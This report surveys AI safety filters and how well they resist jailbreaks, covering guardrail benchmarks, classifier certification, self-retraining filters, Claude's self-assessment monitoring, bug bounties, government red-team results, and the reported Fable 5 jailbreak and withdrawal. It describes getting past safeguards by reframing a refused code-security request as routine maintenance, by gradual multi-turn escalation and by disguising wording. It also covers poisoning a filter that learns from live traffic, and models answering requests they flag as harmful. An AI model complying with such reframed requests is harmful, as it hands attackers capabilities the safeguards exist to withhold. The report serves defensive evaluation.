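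Adding more filters of the same type does not solve this. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for specific types of harm, so a request outside those types can pass them all. In its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises updates as it learns about unanticipated risks. But building a filter for a new risk can take a long time. Anthropic had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for over a year before it introduced a classifier for dangerous nuclear conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That classifier was 96% accurate in testing.

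A harmful request can be new to the classifier but already covered by the policy. A policy against fraud, for example, covers a scam that somebody invents tomorrow. Whether the filter catches that scam depends on how broadly the classifier learned the idea of fraud.

### Public tests and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten downloadable filters, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Allen AI. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

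The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts (38%) were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones (7%). A filter that approved everything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Comparing results on the harmful prompts alone is fairer. Young does not report those results separately for each set, but the last two columns show the ranges consistent with the published totals.

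| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

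The three filters with the best public scores really did do much worse on the new prompts, while the other two did little or no worse. Llama Guard 3 8B missed more than 70% of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its apparent drop of 26 percentage points comes from the different mix of prompts in each set.

The real falls may have occurred because test questions leaked into the training data. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them, deliberately or by accident. A filter may then catch those prompts without having learned to detect the harm in them. Young suspects this but accepts that the results cannot prove it.

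The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. One public prompt is an outright request for a script to hijack computers. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Another is a question about what protects against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. A trainee in computer security might ask the same question, so a filter that allows it may simply be applying a different policy. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the result.

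Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones would help to tell the explanations apart. If it missed many of those too, a leak would be more likely. Whatever the cause, an operator cannot rely on a public score to predict how a filter will handle its own users' requests, and should test the filter on unpublished prompts.

Young also found that two filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. Nvidia's Nemotron filter did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young suggests that these models fell back on their original training as general-purpose assistants. Users would not normally see a filter's output, but an operator must decide how the software handles a missing verdict. If the software treats it as approval, the harmful request goes through.

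### Trying to prove that a filter has no gaps

Even a good test checks a filter only on the prompts it includes. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead tried to certify whole regions of inputs, that is, to prove that a filter would flag every input in them.

Their method uses the last step of a classifier's computation. By then, the classifier has turned the text into a long list of activations, which act as coordinates, so each text is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions or nearly that many. Texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. The researchers took 10,000 toxic texts, found their points and drew a tight box around them. They then calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box:

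z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the classifier's coefficient for coordinate i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for that coordinate, and b is a constant. σ converts the result into a probability. If this lowest probability is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags every point in the box, including points no one has tested.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with coefficients 2 and −1, and b is zero. If the first coordinate ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest score in the box is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, so a filter with a 50% threshold flags the whole box. If the second coordinate can go up to 6, the lowest score is −2, or 12%, and the filter misses part of the box.

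Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every box they drew had a gap, even when they grouped the texts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster. A gap does not necessarily contain a harmful text that the filter would miss, because some parts of a box may not correspond to any possible sentence. The researchers could not turn points back into words to check.

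The classifier did miss some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes. Some scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, while the thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. These misses make the proof less informative than it sounds, because a single box drawn around all the texts must contain a gap if the classifier misses even one of them. Running the classifier on the same texts would have shown that the box could not be certified.

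Their second method, which is more informative, describes the toxic texts as one or more bell-shaped clouds of points and calculates what share of this modelled distribution the classifier scores above its threshold. At the thresholds that best balanced missed toxic texts against false alarms, the share was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Llama had done best in an ordinary test, where it caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones. So a classifier can catch every toxic text in a small test and still leave a fifth of the modelled distribution uncovered, although that figure depends on how well the clouds fit the real texts.

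Lowering a filter's threshold can raise its certified share, but it can also make the filter flag many more harmless texts. When the researchers lowered BERT's threshold until it caught every toxic text in the ordinary test, its certified share rose from 55% to 100%, but its false positives rose from 6 to 59 out of 100 harmless texts.

These results provide little evidence about how many gaps commercial filters have. Kezins and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves, only to detect toxicity, and two of the three use old, small models. A deployed system may combine several scores, as Anthropic's does with its probe and classifier, so it may still catch a request that one of them misses. The method also requires access to the classifier's parameters, which companies usually keep private.

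A certificate also covers only the kinds of harm in the sample. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not cover weapons, privacy violations or help with self-harm, so those harms would get no certificate. Even a perfect proof about known harms would therefore not show how a filter responds to a new kind.

### A filter that retrains itself

If developers cannot prepare a filter for every new threat, they can try to update it faster. Ming and colleagues describe a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that retrains a small filter (1.7 billion parameters) whenever staff confirm that something harmful is getting past it.

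The company's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, red-teaming, research papers and online forums. New harms are harder to find because the requests look ordinary, so the software also searches customer traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It gives each conversation x a novelty score:

s(x) = average of [1 − cos(x, x′)] over the 10 nearest training examples x′

The cosine (cos) measures how similar two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. A conversation far from everything in the training data gets a high score. The software groups high-scoring conversations and sends any group of 30 or more to the security team, which decides whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. Anthropic has also looked for new threats by analysing users' conversations in bulk with a tool called Clio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to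 detect abuse* (2024).

Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harm, the harmless half covers the same subject, much as Anthropic's constitution includes permitted chemistry. For example, a request for betting tips has a counterpart that discourages gambling. Another step checks the examples and keeps every one that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus a sample of the easier ones.

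The software then trains a fresh copy of the filter on the examples from all rounds so far. It qualifies for release only if its F1 score reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The researchers followed six rounds in detail.

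| New threat, in order | Kind | F1 at the start | F1 just before its own round | F1 after its own round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Wording | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | Harm | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | Harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Harm | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | Wording | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
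| Mathematical symbols | Wording | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The fourth column shows that training the filter on other threats helped it little with a new one. Three rounds of updates on other threats raised its gambling score by only about 8 points, and the gambling round then added nearly 39. Training on one disguise also helped fairly little with the next. But the filter got better at recognising new examples of the same disguise. After the role-play round, its score on a separate set based on a published role-play attack rose from 88.6 to 98.0.

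The original filter also made different mistakes on different threats. It caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling. It caught 97.4% of harmful role play, but this is weak evidence that it generalised to new wording, because it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role play. After the round for each threat, the filter caught about 98–99% of harmful requests and blocked less than 2% of harmless ones.

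Automatically detecting unusual text would not have replaced the human search for new harms. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when a detector finds unusual inputs. The detector never flagged the false claims about territory or the dangerous misinformation, because their form was not unusual.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over manually. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models writing the examples handled badly. The system works only on single requests or exchanges, so it does not address attacks spread over a conversation. Sangfor's researchers helped to run the evaluation, and the evaluation's test sets do not show how many false positives customers now see.

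Attackers can try to manipulate a filter that learns from live traffic. They could send many odd but harmless messages about a competitor's product, hoping the filter will learn to block the subject. They could also surround a harmful request with innocent ones so that reviewers dismiss the whole group. The minimum group size of thirty messages offers little protection against either attack, because that many messages are easy to produce.

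Ming and colleagues rely mainly on the security team to confirm examples and so keep manipulated ones out, and they chose not to automate that step. Training each version from scratch also lets the company discard a bad round completely. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers did not test them against anyone trying to poison the data. The language models expand about 30 confirmed examples into thousands, so an early mistake by the team could affect many of them.

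Whoever runs the loop also decides what counts as harm. Sangfor bases its categories of harm on the rules of the place where it deploys the filter, and they include subverting state power and damaging the nation's reputation. A system that can train a filter to catch gambling scams in a day can also train it to block a political opinion in that time.

### Asking the chatbot afterwards

General-purpose models may recognise unfamiliar harms better than small filters because they have learned about far more of the world. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that asking such a model whether a question was harmful worked much better than specialised products on the market. However, Claude 3.7 still answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

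Anthropic now uses this ability to monitor conversations after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user sees none of this. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed, according to a 2026 report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*.

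On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations caught. If the stronger classifier found only 80% of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment found none of the others, self-assessment would have caught about 62% of the total. Some apparent false positives could also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The comparison is least informative about harms that nobody has named, because both models could miss them.

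An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence of generalisation. The company left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training for self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that Claude still caught nearly as many of these conversations, including at least 80% of those involving fraud. In another test, the share of misuse caught rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. A large model evidently does not need labelled examples of every harm. But Claude's original training included text about fraud and hacking, which showed that people consider them harmful. The experiment therefore tested whether Claude could catch a known harm without labelled examples, which is easier than catching one that society has not yet recognised.

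Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, this included a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams built on false relationships. These cases show that a second check is useful, but child abuse and fraud were already forbidden, so the existing filters had failed to recognise familiar harms.

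A model fooled by a jailbreak may be fooled again when it reviews the conversation. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that a small separate filter understands less but is isolated from the prompt that fooled the chatbot. O’Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that no model can override. The objection to self-assessment is serious, but some models answer questions they can identify as harmful, so a model can recognise harm even when it fails to refuse.

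凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because adaptive attackers can learn from each block which attempts to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Each night the company groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety staff.

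## How hard are the best-defended chatbots to break?

Skilled testers have needed from a few hours to about a hundred hours to break the best-defended chatbots, and many got only part of what they wanted. Testers have broken less protected models within minutes. Published success rates range from 0% to 88%, largely because the testers attacked different systems and defined success differently.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

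Anthropic first tested an early prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers with a bug bounty. Participants had two months to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants, who each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

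An empty result like this sets only a loose limit. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

The chance of finding none falls to 5% when rT, the expected number found, is about 3. Finding none in 3,000 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of one per 1,000 hours of work. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which made it a harder target than a filter a company could sell.

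In automated tests, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The tests used 10,000 machine-written prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at classifiers. That made the tests demanding, but the prompts didn't adapt to the chatbot's responses.

A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 tested the system against people who could adapt their attacks, using eight questions about chemical weapons. About 13,960 people tried it, and 339 got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

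Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline because it required feeding the model parts of one answer and changing the prompt for several questions. The other two entrants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. A rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well within the range consistent with the earlier bounty, in which no one found one, although the two tests used different questions.

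The challenge made some things easier for attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and did not investigate users who kept triggering them, though it normally would. But a determined group could work for much longer than a week, and for a larger reward than the $20,000 Anthropic offered for the first universal jailbreak.

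### Weaknesses per query

For the 2026 generation, Cunningham and colleagues measured how often red-teamers found a serious weakness, which is more informative than whether they found one at all. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the chatbot to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each answer had to meet at least half as many marking criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Language models wrote the criteria and marked the answers.

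| Design | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Queries per weakness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000–100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000–930,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000–350,000 |
| Final design, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000–7.8 million |

The intervals in the last column treat the discoveries as random events at a steady rate. If testers expect μ weaknesses in a given number of queries, the Poisson formula gives the chance of finding exactly k:

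P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The lower limit of the interval is the μ at which the chance of k or more discoveries is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the μ at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. The interval is 0.24 to 7.2 for two discoveries and 6.9 to 22.2 for 13. Dividing the number of queries by these limits gives the intervals in the table.

The exchange classifier's apparent halving of the rate could easily be luck, because its interval contains the older pair's entire interval. If the two designs were equally weak, the exchange classifier would account for an average of 3.7 of the 15 weaknesses, based on its share of the queries, and for two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

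Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence of progress. Attackers found eight weaknesses in them over 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the older pair. If nothing had improved, the chance of a result at least this good would be only about 4%. That figure is approximate because the researchers changed the questions and the bounty's rewards between tests and used the filters to guard different Claude models. Attackers also learn as they go, so they don't find weaknesses at a steady rate.

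The hours testers spent matter as much as the queries they made. Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair answered all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, roughly a working year for one person, but found its only serious weakness in 30 hours. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it is a poor guide to how long the most skilled attacker would need.

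A total of 198,000 queries is not necessarily large. The testers sent only about one every 32 seconds on average, and the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 used more than three times as many against each filter.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, meaning one that answered all eight questions in enough detail. The attack behind the design's only serious weakness must therefore have answered six or seven. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the attack might well meet that definition.

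The two-stage cascade shows how much a result can depend on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no attack that answered all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final design. It thanks the British and American governments' institutes and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, for testing "various versions", without specifying whether these included the final one.

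### Fable 5's bug bounty

The main tests before Fable 5's release covered hacking, which often requires a model to carry out a long series of actions. In the system card, Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one hacking task, from universal ones, which work for most or all such tasks. It expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to hold indefinitely.

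Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. Participants could write their own system prompts, send several prompts per task and get help from other AI models, provided the guarded model did the key intellectual work.

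In the public part of the bounty, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The private part targeted Fable 5 itself, and its 2,000 submissions included no successful jailbreak.

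By the same formula, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one about every 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The private result is weaker evidence because 2,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of one in 670.

Anthropic also commissioned or carried out several other tests.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
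| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited one Firefox vulnerability |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 at launch | 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No help with single harmful requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then some attacks of several steps |
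| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% success, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

The unnamed partner and the Institute both tested the launch version with single requests about hacking. Thirty known techniques all failed, but people who could invent a new one succeeded within hours. The results again show the gap between static and adaptive testing, this time on one of the most heavily guarded models available.

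By launch, the Institute had not got Fable 5 to carry out a long attack from start to finish, and was still trying. It cautioned that the results were interim and came from a short testing period, and that it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. Its times are therefore not comparable with those for other models. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect attackers before they do large-scale harm.

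The automated attacker's tasks were mostly simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks. That is reassuring about complete attacks, but a criminal who can do most of the work without AI may need help with only one simple step.

### The Institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them now took longer for some models and some kinds of request. In the clearest example, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

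*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the two times in this comparison at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Davies, who works at the Institute, also reports that in one case it took five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The 40-fold increase is between two selected models, so it does not show that the industry as a whole improved by that much. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the increase as progress between model generations, but adds that protection still varies across companies. Davies found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks and accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

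According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the Institute says robustness usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put into its safeguards. This fits the difference between subjects, since companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biological weapons, and a model with those filters may still be easy to jailbreak on another subject.

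Seven hours is not long, but the Institute's testers are experts and sometimes have help that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them tell whether a failed attempt came close. An ordinary user learns only that the filter blocked the attempt, and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak.

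### OpenAI and Google under the same test

The bounties are hard to compare because each had its own rules. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The forbidden requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both cost far less to jailbreak, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. If the $14,000 figure is the top of that range, the cheapest jailbreak cost less than $140.

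The $14,000 is a minimum, since nobody found out what a successful attack on either model would have cost. A criminal group could afford that amount. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* advertised a larger sum, up to $25,000, for a working universal jailbreak covering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Where the 88% comes from

In July 2026, news reports appeared to contradict these results. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives attack success rates of up to 88% in its headline. Readers would assume that Cisco's researchers had obtained forbidden information about biological weapons in 88% of their attempts on at least one model.

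The figure comes from a broader study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 27 May 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also made 6,986 attacks in multi-turn conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. Some of the results follow.

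| Model | Success with a single message | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88.3% is the rate for one Grok model, with its reasoning switched off, across every kind of harm in the study, from murder to branded content and attempts to extract hidden prompts. Conley and Chang had only about five multi-turn attacks per model in most categories, and they warn against drawing conclusions about how weak a given model is in a given category. The 88.3% therefore doesn't measure how well Grok resists requests about biological weapons.

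The Wall Street Journal also reported that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. The Next Web gives no success rate for this demonstration and no measure of how useful the answers would have been to someone making a weapon. It also reports more worrying evidence from real use. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts.

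Conley and Chang chose prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, and relied on success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them. They also tested models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. Their success rates therefore do not predict how often an ordinary user would succeed.

Success against Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.1% with single messages to 7.9% in conversations, even though an attacker with more turns should do at least as well. The two tests probably used different requests as well as different numbers of turns, so persistence may not explain all of the rise for other models.

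Some of the study's findings are still convincing. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast under otherwise identical conditions, so an operator's choice of settings can greatly affect safety. A separate test by FAR.AI also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models much harder to break than Google's and xAI's. The two tests used different model versions, requests and measures of success, so their agreement is better evidence about the providers than either ranking alone.

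### How both claims can be true

Anthropic's "no universal jailbreaks" and Cisco's conclusion that no model is fully resistant come from different tests. Anthropic tested whether one technique could unlock a whole set of dangerous tasks, while Cisco measured how often an attack achieved its aim on a single request.

Suppose each of an attacker's jailbreaks has a 25% chance of working on any particular question, about the rate for GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations. If the results are independent, the chances for one jailbreak tried on eight questions are

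at least one answer = 1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 90%

all eight answers = 0.25^8 = 1 in 65,536

The same model could look poorly protected on the first measure and almost unbreakable on the second. Universal jailbreaks are more common than this calculation predicts, because a jailbreak that gets past a filter once is more likely to do so again, so real results are not independent. But the pattern was similar in Anthropic's public challenge, where 339 people got past at least one question, four got past all eight, and one team did so with a clearly universal jailbreak.

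Which measure is more useful depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants a single abusive text needs only one success. Building a weapon takes many correct answers, and a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from finding a new technique for each. But a universal jailbreak is not always necessary, since two entrants in the public challenge got all eight answers with jailbreaks that Anthropic did not consider universal.

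Results also depend on what the user asks about, since a filter for weapons of mass destruction doesn't block profanity. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, with separate scores for how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks the technique unlocks. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works. Cisco's percentages don't distinguish between jailbreaks in this way.

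A shared scale might settle some arguments about individual jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that somebody claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone within days of its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim and defended its classifiers. If a user gets the model to discuss a forbidden subject but the classifier still blocks the dangerous details, people can disagree about whether that counts as a jailbreak.

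### Who sells what

Most of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests models for vulnerabilities and adds guardrails, so alarming results about unprotected models help its business. It also uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos for red-teaming. Anthropic sells access to the models it tests, and it designed the bounty and decided what counted as success.

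0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it held eleven working jailbreaks for Fable 5 before another one became public. Bounty companies benefit from a steady supply of jailbreaks, and the same post promotes 0DIN's programme. The number alone does not show how many of the eleven would have helped with a serious attack.

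Neither FAR.AI nor the Institute sells a rival guardrail, but both have tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers with the company's cooperation. That gives them better access than most outsiders have, and may also give them a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

These interests affect what each organisation measures and publicises more than they cast doubt on the raw counts. The most credible findings are those that go against the publisher's interest. Anthropic, for example, reported that experts had found universal jailbreaks in its two-stage system and that the Institute had made rapid progress against Fable 5, although it had commercial reasons to leave out both.

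## What happens after a guardrail is broken?

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can block the technique, ban the people using it, withdraw the model, or decide the breach is too minor to matter. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how to respond to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and users worldwide lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

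Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times before then and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, tested the model's guardrails. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write that Amazon set off the crackdown almost by accident.

The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote patches when they reworded the request as routine maintenance. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, as Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability,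 according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next 24 hours from sources in the government and the company.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call officials too |
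| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, by an official's account |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by an Anthropic source's account |
| About 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls on both models |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The move alarmed politicians abroad and strengthened calls for countries to build AI that a foreign government cannot switch off.

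### The government's reasons

The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, defended the administration's position. He said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

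An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This explains why the administration acted only against Anthropic's two newest models, even if the same request worked on other companies' models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, so a failure of Fable's guardrails could in principle expose abilities that no other public model had.

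The two sides disagree about what the government asked for. The Anthropic source said the 1 p.m. call mentioned a national security threat without giving details. But Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. An unnamed source suggested that choosing Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have helped bring on the controls. If so, Anthropic had the report before the letter arrived, and could have known about the technique even if the call did not describe it.

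Other motives are harder to establish. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the controls had anything to do with the company's earlier disputes with the government.

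### Did the technique count as a jailbreak?

Anthropic called the technique narrow and disagreed that it justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

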